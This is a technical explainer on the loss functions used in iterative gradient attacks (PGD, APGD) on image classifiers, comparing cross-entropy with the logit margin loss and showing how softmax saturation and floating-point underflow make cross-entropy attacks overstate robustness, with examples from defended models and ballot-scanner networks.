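# Loss Functions for Iterative Gradient Attacks on Image Classifiers

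## What does an iterative gradient attack maximise, and why is there a choice?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it return a wrong label. Researchers call an image with such changes an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one an adversarial attack. Iterative gradient attacks are the usual tool for testing how well a classifier resists such changes. The attacker has full access to the network and alters the image in many small steps, each meant to increase the attack loss, a number computed from the network's output. The attacker chooses this loss, and different choices can give quite different estimates of how well the same network resists attack.

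### From pixels to a label

The last layer of the network produces one real number per class, the logits z_1 ... z_K. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people commonly read as probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. For example, suppose a classifier with four classes gives an image of the first class the logits (10, 4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 22,026, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the softmax probabilities are roughly 0.9974, 0.0025, 0.0001 and 0.00005. The classifier is correct and very confident. The second class is the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit.

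An attack needs a limit on how far it may change the image, since otherwise it could replace the image with a picture of something else. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three distance measures in common use. This kind of testing mostly uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L-infinity ball of radius epsilon around an image is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than epsilon. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) scales pixel values between 0 and 1 and uses the customary radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). A radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight of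 the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack within this ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark. It usually starts from a random point in the ball and then repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) )

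Here y is the true class, L the attack loss and α the step size. The attack first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It keeps only the sign of each component and moves each pixel value up or down by α. The projection, Proj, then takes any value that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed one. For the L-infinity ball this is simple clipping, one pixel value at a time, with a further clip to keep the image valid. (The attack climbs rather than descends. The name has stuck all the same.)

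The attack uses the sign of the gradient because each pixel value has its own separate limit on how far it can change. If the loss is close to linear over one step, moving each value by the full α in the direction that increases the loss raises it as much as a step of that size can. The size of a gradient component therefore does not matter unless it is exactly zero, in which case its sign is also zero and the pixel value does not change.

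The local maximum that PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Evaluators therefore run it from several random points and count the attack as successful on an image if any run succeeds. On a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against 40-step PGD with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, adds momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous one. It also sets its own step size, which starts large. When progress stalls, APGD halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

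The same procedure is also used for defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image afresh and trains the network to classify the attacked version correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss over the ball and the training minimises the result over the network's parameters. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. More recently, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in a public catalogue of defences. The averages over all 98 models in the same track are 87.49% and 53.44%. The accuracies under attack in *VanillaBench* come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard minimum test. Adversarial training remains the dominant defence,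 according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

### Why misclassification itself gives no gradient

The attacker wants to maximise the error, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, but the error cannot serve as L in the update. Suppose a small step moves the logits of the example from (10, 4, 1, 0) to (9.9, 4.1, 1, 0). The attack has made progress, but the error is 0 both before and after the step. The gradient of the error is zero everywhere except at the boundary between two classes, where the error jumps and the gradient does not exist. PGD would therefore never leave its starting point.

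The attack therefore needs a differentiable function of the logits in place of the error. The two most common ones, in the notation of Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, are

cross-entropy loss: CE = −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K) )

margin loss: M = −z_y + (highest z_i among the wrong classes)

The cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the true class's softmax probability and log is the natural logarithm. Most developers train classifiers with this loss, which largely explains why attackers adopted it. The margin loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit. Many papers call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven candidate functions in 2016. For the logits (10, 4, 1, 0), where the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy is −log 0.9974, or about 0.0026,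 and the margin loss is 4 − 10 = −6.

There are many more candidate losses. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses eight, four of which came from automated searches. The definition of the problem does not determine which loss to use. An attack loss has to meet two demands, and the known losses meet them to different degrees.

The first requirement is that a high loss should mean the classifier is wrong. The margin loss meets this requirement exactly, because a positive margin means that some wrong class scores higher than the true one. Cross-entropy meets it only loosely, as four sets of logits for the same four-class problem show.

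| Logits (first class true) | Error | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.0026 | −6 |
| (9, 5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.019 | −4 |
| (6, 6.5, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| (0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.28 | −0.15 |

The last row has the highest cross-entropy in the table, but the classifier is still right, with a probability of about 0.28 for the true class and 0.24 for each of the others. An attacker who chose between the last two rows by cross-entropy would pick the last, and the attack would fail. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) based their case against cross-entropy on this kind of comparison in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

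When the cross-entropy is between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier can be right or wrong. Below log 2, about 0.69, the true class's probability is above one half, so the classifier must be right. Above log K, that probability is below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability. The ambiguous range runs from 0.69 to 1.39 for four classes, and from 0.69 to 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

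Because of this mismatch, even an attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly can miss an error within its reach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, and three logits: −x_2, −x_1 and x_1. At the point (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is the true one. The attack may move the point by up to 0.8 in straight-line distance. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still right. The margin is highest at about (0.57, −0.43), where the third logit, 0.57, exceeds the first, 0.43, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is 0.97 at the correct point and only 0.92 at the error, because at the correct point both wrong classes are close behind the true one, and their combined probability outweighs that of a single wrong class slightly ahead.

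Robey and colleagues prove that if the highest margin in the ball is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise no adversarial example exists. Maximising the margin exactly would therefore find an adversarial example whenever there is one, but PGD is not guaranteed to reach the maximum. The effect of the mismatch on real networks has to be measured, and Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses performed about equally well on most models.

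The second requirement is that the gradient must be nonzero and lead towards an error inside the ball. The 0-or-1 error meets the first requirement perfectly but fails this one completely. Cross-entropy can also fall short, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. In the example, the loss starts at 0.0026, barely above its minimum of zero.

### What makes one loss stronger than another

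Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. An image that the classifier gets wrong before the attack counts as an error, so robust accuracy at radius zero equals ordinary accuracy. One loss is stronger than another if it leaves a lower robust accuracy on the same model with the same amount of computation.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that new attacks have often beaten old ones in papers that tested the two on different models or gave them different amounts of computation. Giving every attack the same number of steps does not equalise computation, because some attacks make more passes through the network per step than others, and restarts multiply the number of passes. *AttackBench* therefore counts forward and backward passes and stops every attack at the same total.

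The final value of the loss is not a reliable measure of robust accuracy. Different losses have different scales, and even values of the same loss can mislead. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the cross-entropy at every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves.

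The choice of loss can substantially change the robust accuracy an attack measures. Croce and Hein ran APGD with the same budget on 43 defended models from the literature. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss, so cross-entropy made the models look about 4.5 points more robust. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where PGD left 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps, compared with 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes that no single loss does equally well on all robust models, and treats the loss as a setting to tune, like the step size.

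All of these figures can overstate robustness, because an attack may be too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. When it does find one, running the classifier on the altered image confirms it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) notes that if an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the test images, at most a fraction 1 − E can be robust. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower.

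Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. But they maximised cross-entropy, so the clustering doesn't show whether maximising a different loss would find misclassifications that all those runs missed. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the Mądry group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% with an attack that switches to a different loss at each restart.

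A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. A verifier tries to prove that no point in the ball changes the label, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to make such proofs easy, uses certified accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy. Exact verification is NP-hard in general, so practical verifiers rely on approximations and fail to certify some robust images. For one MNIST network, Maleki and Adibi report an upper bound of 48%. A single verifier certified 22% of the images and two in combination certified 36%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 36% and 48%.

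## Why does the cross-entropy gradient vanish on a confident classifier?

On the running example, cross-entropy is only 0.0026 and its gradient is also small. Both shrink further as the classifier becomes more confident. This would do PGD little harm in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and range, so on some classifiers the computed gradient is exactly zero at every pixel. The attack then never leaves its starting point, and the classifier looks robust.

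### The gradient as a weighted sum

Cross-entropy is −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K) ). Differentiating the logarithm divides each exp(z_i) by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the definition of the softmax probability p_i. The second part of the loss therefore has the gradient p_1 ∇z_1 + ... + p_K ∇z_K, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image. Separating the true class y from the wrong classes j gives

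∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_j ∇z_j   (sum over the wrong classes j)

The probabilities sum to 1, so p_y − 1 is minus the sum of all the p_j. Substituting this into the first term gives

∇CE = Σ p_j ∇(z_j − z_y)   (sum over the wrong classes j)

Each term points in the direction that most quickly raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, and its weight is that wrong class's probability. For the logits (10, 4, 1, 0), the three weights are 0.00247, 0.00012 and 0.00005. The runner-up class has about 94% of the total weight, so it largely determines the attack's direction.

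The weights p_j add up to 1 − p_y, so every term in the sum approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. Researchers call this saturation. The terms shrink quickly because p_j is at most exp(−(z_y − z_j)), a bound that falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit added to the gap between the two logits.

A classifier can become saturated without changing any of its predictions. Multiplying all its logits by 10 preserves their order, and therefore every predicted class, but makes the classifier far more confident. Croce and Hein point out that a large enough factor makes the confidence arbitrarily high. The factor also multiplies each ∇(z_j − z_y), but this growth is only linear, while p_j declines exponentially, so the gradient still vanishes. Ordinary training tends to push the logits apart in the same way, because scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy on every image the classifier already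 gets right, even though accuracy on those images cannot improve.

### Rounding and underflow

A small gradient does not by itself weaken the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each component. A component of −3 × 10⁻²⁸ lowers the pixel value by the full step size, just as −0.3 would.

In exact arithmetic, extreme confidence would simplify the attack. Multiplying the example's logits by 10 reduces the third class's weight to about 10⁻¹³ of the runner-up's, so the cross-entropy gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the margin loss gradient.

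The harm comes from the number format. Most deep-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, have a fixed number of digits and an exponent. This format can store very small numbers such as 10⁻²⁷ with good relative precision, but it rounds numbers very close to 1, such as 1 − 10⁻²⁷, to exactly 1. The next number above 1 that it can store is about 1.0000001.

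This affects the first form of the gradient, which standard software computes. As confidence grows, p_y rounds to 1 and the factor p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero, while the p_j are still far from rounding to zero. The true class's term disappears, leaving Σ p_j ∇z_j. The attack is still directed at raising the wrong classes' logits, but no longer at lowering the true class's logit.

Losing this half of the direction can make the attack step the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's logit at a rate of 3. The runner-up's logit minus the true class's then changes at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2, so the attack should darken the pixel. After rounding, only the +1 remains, so the attack brightens the pixel instead. In a network where the two logits always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, either half alone gives the correct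 sign. A program that multiplies each p_j directly by the gradient of z_j − z_y keeps both halves as long as p_j is not zero.

At still higher confidence, p_j becomes zero as well. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller underflows, meaning the computer stores it as exactly zero. Once all the p_j have underflowed, every component of the gradient is zero, and PGD does not move for the rest of the run.

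*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the gap between the two highest logits at which underflow occurs in three common formats. The spacing of floating-point numbers just above 1 determines the gap at which p_y − 1 rounds to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this spacing in its error bounds.

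| Number format | Spacing just above 1 | Gap at which p_y − 1 becomes 0 | Gap at which the whole gradient becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹⁰ | about 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²³ | about 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵² | about 36.7 | 744.44 |

The last column assumes that the computer uses subnormal numbers, the smallest values in a format, which it stores with fewer digits than usual. In the 32-bit format, they lie below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Some fast arithmetic modes replace them with zero, which lowers the 32-bit limit from 103 to about 87.

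### The running example at three scales

The table shows the four-class example computed in 32-bit arithmetic with all the logits multiplied by 1, 10 and 100. The classifier's decision is the same in all three rows.

| Logits | p_y − 1 | Runner-up's p_j | Third class's p_j | Fourth class's p_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1, 0) | −0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 |
| (100, 40, 10, 0) | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
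| (1000, 400, 100, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the original scale, the two highest logits differ by 6 and the computed gradient is accurate, because rounding changes p_y − 1 by only a few parts in 100,000.

At ten times the scale the gap is 60, between the two 32-bit limits. The exact value of p_y − 1 is about −8.8 × 10⁻²⁷, but the computer stores zero. The runner-up's probability stays nonzero, so PGD still moves, but without the true-class half of its direction. The last two probabilities are subnormal and may also become zero, depending on the hardware, but they are so much smaller than the runner-up's that losing them makes almost no difference.

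At a hundred times the scale, the gap is 600. The runner-up's exact probability is about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁶¹, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic this probability would remain nonzero, but p_y − 1 would still round to zero.

Underflow can also affect only some of the pixels. Backpropagation multiplies these small factors from the last layer by further numbers on the way back to the image. Where those numbers are well below 1, a value that was nonzero at the last layer can underflow before it reaches a pixel.

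### Rescaling the logits of a defended model

*Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim et al., 2019) presented a defended CIFAR-10 classifier that classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly. When Croce and Hein ran APGD with cross-entropy against it at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), robust accuracy was 79.67%, so the attack succeeded on fewer than 2% of test images. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 40.22%. The paper had reported 43.17%, so its evaluation had not relied on an attack that failed in this way.

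To test whether the scale of the logits caused the gradient to vanish, Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. The four versions make identical decisions and therefore have the same adversarial examples. On 1,000 test images, Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy under PGD and, for correctly classified images, the share of gradient components equal to zero. With the original logits, nearly every component was zero and PGD was almost ineffective. Dividing the logits brought them into a range where the gradient was no longer zero, and PGD then estimated robustness much more accurately.

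The experiment isolates the cause well because it changed only the scale of the logits and kept the network's weights, the images, the loss and the attack the same. Adversarial examples existed within the ball all along, but PGD could not find them using the gradient computed from the undivided logits. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

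Yu and Xu later plotted the gap between this classifier's two highest logits and found values in the thousands. Most are far beyond the 32-bit limit of 103, and many exceed the 64-bit limit of 744, so switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not fix the attack. To stop the gradient from underflowing in 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 5,000 must be divided by about 50. In their own test with 100 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the margin loss. On an MNIST classifier with the same defence, the figures were 99.28% and 94.68%.

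Saturation this severe appears to be unusual among defended models. Yu and Xu plotted the same gap for two others. It never exceeded 10 for TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, and was always below 1 for a defence called hypersphere embedding. Gaps this small cannot cause underflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Cross-entropy was still clearly the weaker loss against hypersphere embedding, leaving robust accuracy at 61.43% compared with 55.35% for the margin loss, so it must have weaknesses other than a gradient that becomes zero.

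Yu and Xu suggest that rounding errors are one cause. They attacked the TRADES model with a version of PGD that rescales the logits at every step to keep the gap between the top two at a chosen value T. When T was above the underflow limit of the number format, the attack changed nothing and robust accuracy equalled clean accuracy. Below the limit, the attack's strength still varied with T. In a two-class calculation with 16-bit numbers, the relative rounding error of the gradient also varied with T and was smallest near T = 1. Yu and Xu take the similarity of the two patterns as evidence that rounding weakens the attack, so their own loss rescales the logits before the softmax.

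Their comparison of number formats makes this explanation doubtful, at least for 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary PGD found nearly the same robust accuracy on the TRADES model with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit format rounds about 500 million times more finely than the 32-bit one, so if rounding were weakening the attack, switching to 64-bit should have made it noticeably stronger. Rescaling also has an effect that would occur even in exact arithmetic. A larger T concentrates the weights p_j on the runner-up instead of spreading them more evenly over the wrong classes, so varying T changes the direction of the attack as well as its numerical accuracy.

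### Ballot scanners: saturation without a defence

Defensive distillation, an early defence, also appeared to work because the logits were very large. The classifiers so far were all built to resist attack, but in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in networks with only ordinary training. As far as they know, they were the first to do so.

Mahmood and colleagues studied a task from United States elections, in which a scanner must detect whether a voter has filled in the oval next to a candidate's name. The images are 40 by 50 pixels and fall into two classes, marked and blank. They trained six common types of classifier on each of two greyscale data sets, but did not test any manufacturer's software. One data set contains 42,679 ovals that are either clearly blank or clearly filled. The other adds 423,703 artificial images close to the border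 between a mark and a blank.

The task with clear ovals is so easy that all six classifiers reach at least 99.9% accuracy, and several become extremely confident. To look for zero gradients, Mahmood and colleagues took 500 marked and 500 blank ovals that the classifier had classified correctly and ran 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. They counted an image only if every component of its gradient was exactly zero. The table gives the counts at the first step for the three classifiers they tested this way.

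| Training images | Classifier | Marked ovals with zero gradient (of 500) | Blank ovals with zero gradient (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ovals only | Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 |
| Clear ovals only | Three-layer convolutional network | 500 | 0 |
| Clear ovals only | ResNet-20 | 500 | 500 |
| With borderline images | Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 |
| With borderline images | Three-layer convolutional network | 498 | 0 |
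| With borderline images | ResNet-20 | 23 | 156 |

ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, gave no usable gradient for any of the 1,000 images when it was trained only on clear ovals. Including borderline images in the training set made zero gradients much rarer for ResNet-20 but hardly changed their number for the smaller network.

The second row also shows that a gradient can be small without being zero. On blank ovals, the three-layer network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, but none of the 500 gradients was zero.

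Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax. They worked through the calculation by hand for two borderline images that look alike and belong to the same class. For the first, ResNet-20 produced the logits 49.218 and −48.582, whose exponentials are about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². Adding the second exponential to the first changes nothing at this precision, so the first probability is exactly 1. The second probability underflows to 0. The gradient at the last layer depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which is also (1, 0). The gradient is therefore zero, and backpropagation passes zeros to every earlier layer. The second image had the logits 18.516 and −18.059. Its second probability, about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, is well within range, and its gradient was not zero.

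The first calculation is also borderline because its gap of 97.8 is slightly below the limit of 103.28. The exact quotient is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which a computer that uses subnormal numbers could still store. The calculation gives zero if the arithmetic replaces subnormal numbers with zero, which lowers the limit to about 87. Whether a gradient vanishes can therefore depend on the hardware and its settings as well as on the classifier.

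Mahmood and colleagues also point to TensorFloat-32, a lower-precision format that PyTorch, which they used, applies to convolutions by default on recent Nvidia hardware. It keeps 10 binary digits after the leading one, while the ordinary 32-bit format keeps 23, so the logits are less accurate. But both formats have the same number of exponent bits, so TensorFloat-32 does not underflow much sooner, and the researchers also found zero gradients with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

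The effect on measured robustness was large. Mahmood and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the margin loss at radii from 4/255 to 255/255. These are the robust accuracies of the ResNet-20 that had trained with borderline images:

| Radius | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
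| Margin loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the smallest radius, the attack succeeded on every image with the margin loss but failed on about a sixth of them with cross-entropy. At 16/255 and above, the cross-entropy attack failed on nearly two thirds. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every image in a smaller one. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the rise in measured accuracy to faulty gradients. APGD's step size may contribute. Its first step is twice the radius, so a larger radius moves the image further at the start, possibly into a region where the classifier is saturated and the gradient is zero.

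The ResNet-20 trained only on clear ovals gave an even more misleading result. Under cross-entropy its robust accuracy was 100% at every radius, including 255/255, where the attacker can replace a blank oval with a picture of a filled one. Under the margin loss it was also 100% at 4/255 and 8/255, but fell to 92.1% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. This network does resist small changes, so a test at 8/255 alone would have shown no difference between the two losses.

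For the three-layer network with borderline training images, the cross-entropy attack's failures closely match the zero gradients. At a perturbation size of 32/255, the network kept 49.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the margin-loss attack. Half of the test images were marked ovals, and 498 of the 500 marked ovals in the gradient test had a zero gradient.

According to Mahmood and colleagues, random starting points don't reliably fix the problem, because zero gradients are so frequent on these classifiers that the attack can reach another one after its first step. Not every network has the problem. For the linear support vector machine and for CaiT, a vision transformer, the two losses gave results within 0.2 percentage points of each other at every radius.

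## What changes when PGD maximises a logit margin?

The margin loss is computed from the logits without a softmax, so its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. PGD therefore avoids the underflow that stops cross-entropy attacks on saturated networks. The direction of the attack also changes, because the margin loss targets one wrong class while cross-entropy pushes towards all of them.

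### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner arrived at the margin loss while working on a different problem from PGD's. Their attack has no fixed ball. It searches for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output a chosen target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, f is an objective that should be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random cases. For each case they searched for the best c in 20 rounds of bisection, taking 10,000 steps in each round with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by running averages of its recent gradients.

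The table gives their MNIST results for the version of the attack they later used. Distances are Euclidean, measured between images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and averaged over successful attacks only. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(u)), is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Objective | Quantity it drives down | Success, random target | Mean distance, random target | Success, hardest target |
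|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | Probability margin, cut off at 0 | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| f3 | Softplus of the probability margin | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| f4 | Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| f5 | Minus the logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | Logit margin, cut off at 0 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
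| f7 | Softplus of the logit margin | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The logit margin f6 performed best of the seven objectives Carlini and Wagner compared. It never failed, and it found adversarial examples closer to the original images than the other three objectives that never failed. They call cross-entropy the worst, and it did need the largest changes to the image, but f2, f3 and f4 often found no adversarial example at all.

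The conclusion about cross-entropy is less certain than it appears because the printed formulas for f1 and f5 contain errors. The formula for f1 has the wrong sign, and the one for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The most likely correction makes f5 equal to cross-entropy on the target class plus a constant, and f5 did almost as well as the logit margin.

Carlini and Wagner use the constant c to explain the differences. The target's softmax probability is almost flat near the original image, so an objective built on it needs an enormous c to start changing the image (about a million on average for f4). Once the image starts to change, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same c makes the distance term negligible. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, so a single c works throughout. PGD has neither c nor a distance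 term, so this argument for the logit margin does not apply to it.

Their final objective has one more constant, the confidence κ:

f = max( (highest logit among the other classes) − z_t , −κ )

With κ = 0, f becomes flat as soon as the target class has the highest logit, and the attack then only minimises the distance. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target logit leads the next highest by 20. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks and larger values to produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

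### The same loss inside a fixed ball

Later papers used the CW loss without the rest of the CW attack, so "CW" or "C&W" can mean either the original search for the smallest adversarial change or PGD on a logit margin. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats these as two separate procedures.

The constant κ matters much less inside a ball, because the attack has no distance to reduce once the image is misclassified. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on this loss against their MNIST network in 2017, with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy was 94.0% with the ordinary version and 93.9% with κ = 50. With cross-entropy and the same number of steps, accuracy was 93.2%, so the margin loss was slightly weaker here. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) subtracts κ outside the maximum, where it is only a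 constant and does not affect the gradient.

The same paper also reports a case where accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy rose as the adversarial training radius grew, while accuracy under the margin attack fell. The paper attributes this to training on examples from cross-entropy PGD, which taught the networks to resist that attack in particular. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have judged the larger training radius an improvement.

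### One wrong class instead of a weighted average

Let r be the runner-up class. The gradient of the margin loss is

∇M = ∇(z_r − z_y)

The cross-entropy gradient, Σ p_j ∇(z_j − z_y), spreads its weight over all the wrong classes.

To compare directions alone, divide cross-entropy's weights by their total, 1 − p_y. The share of wrong class j is then

q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)   (sum over the wrong classes k)

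This is a softmax over the wrong classes only. Both losses therefore lower the true class's logit with the same relative weight, and they differ only in which wrong classes' logits they raise.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number s makes the shares proportional to exp(s·z_j). As s grows, the runner-up's share approaches 1, provided no other wrong class ties with it, and the direction of cross-entropy approaches that of the margin. As s shrinks towards zero, the shares approach equality. In the running example, the runner-up's share rises from 33% for s = 0.001 to 41% for s = 0.1 and 94% for s = 1.

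Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, varied s from 0.001 to 1,000 on a TRADES model and found that its accuracy under cross-entropy PGD changed markedly. They attribute the change to vanishing gradients. That can explain the upper end of the range, where the classifier saturates. At the lower end it does not saturate, and a smaller s mainly changes the gradient's direction.

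The number of classes also matters. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and the runner-up's logit is 3 higher than those of the other 998 wrong classes, which are all equal. Cross-entropy then gives the runner-up only 2% of the weight it puts on the wrong classes.

With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(M)), where M is the logit margin. This increases with M, so the gradients of the two losses always point in the same direction, and in exact arithmetic APGD would take the same steps with either loss. The ballot classifiers have two classes, so the gap between the two losses on ResNet-20 must come entirely from limited numerical precision.

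The margin loss can also help single-step attacks. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes MNIST networks whose weights are constrained so that their outputs change only slowly with the image. A one-step sign attack on one of these networks worked only with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, f6, which also produced stronger attacks on the others. This is probably because the constraints keep the logits close together, so cross-entropy spreads its weight over all nine wrong digits, but the paper does not test this explanation.

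### The margin as a difference of two cross-entropies

Write CE_y for the cross-entropy of the true class and CE_t for that of some wrong class t. Both contain the same term, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

CE_y − CE_t = (−z_y + log Σ exp(z_i)) − (−z_t + log Σ exp(z_i)) = z_t − z_y

The logit margin against class t equals the cross-entropy of the true class minus that of class t, so maximising it raises the first and lowers the second. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out this identity in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* for the case where t is the runner-up.

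At the original image, where the classifier is confident in class y, almost all of the margin's gradient comes from the CE_t term of the identity. In the running example, the weights in the gradient of CE_y add up to 1 − p_y = 0.0026, while those in the gradient of CE_t add up to 1 − p_t, which is 0.9975 if t is the runner-up. If the attack continues until the classifier is confident in class t, almost all of the gradient comes from CE_y instead.

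This casts doubt on part of Carlini and Wagner's explanation. They report that the gradient of their cross-entropy objective averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Cross-entropy on the target class should instead have a larger gradient near the original image than at the adversarial example. Their figures would fit cross-entropy on the true class.

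### When the runner-up changes

The runner-up class can change from one step to the next. Suppose the logits are (10, 4, 3.9, 0) and become (9.5, 4.3, 4.4, 0) after a step. The margin gradient switches entirely from the second class to the third. Cross-entropy changes only slightly, with the two classes' shares of the weight on wrong classes going from 52% and 47% to 47% and 52%.

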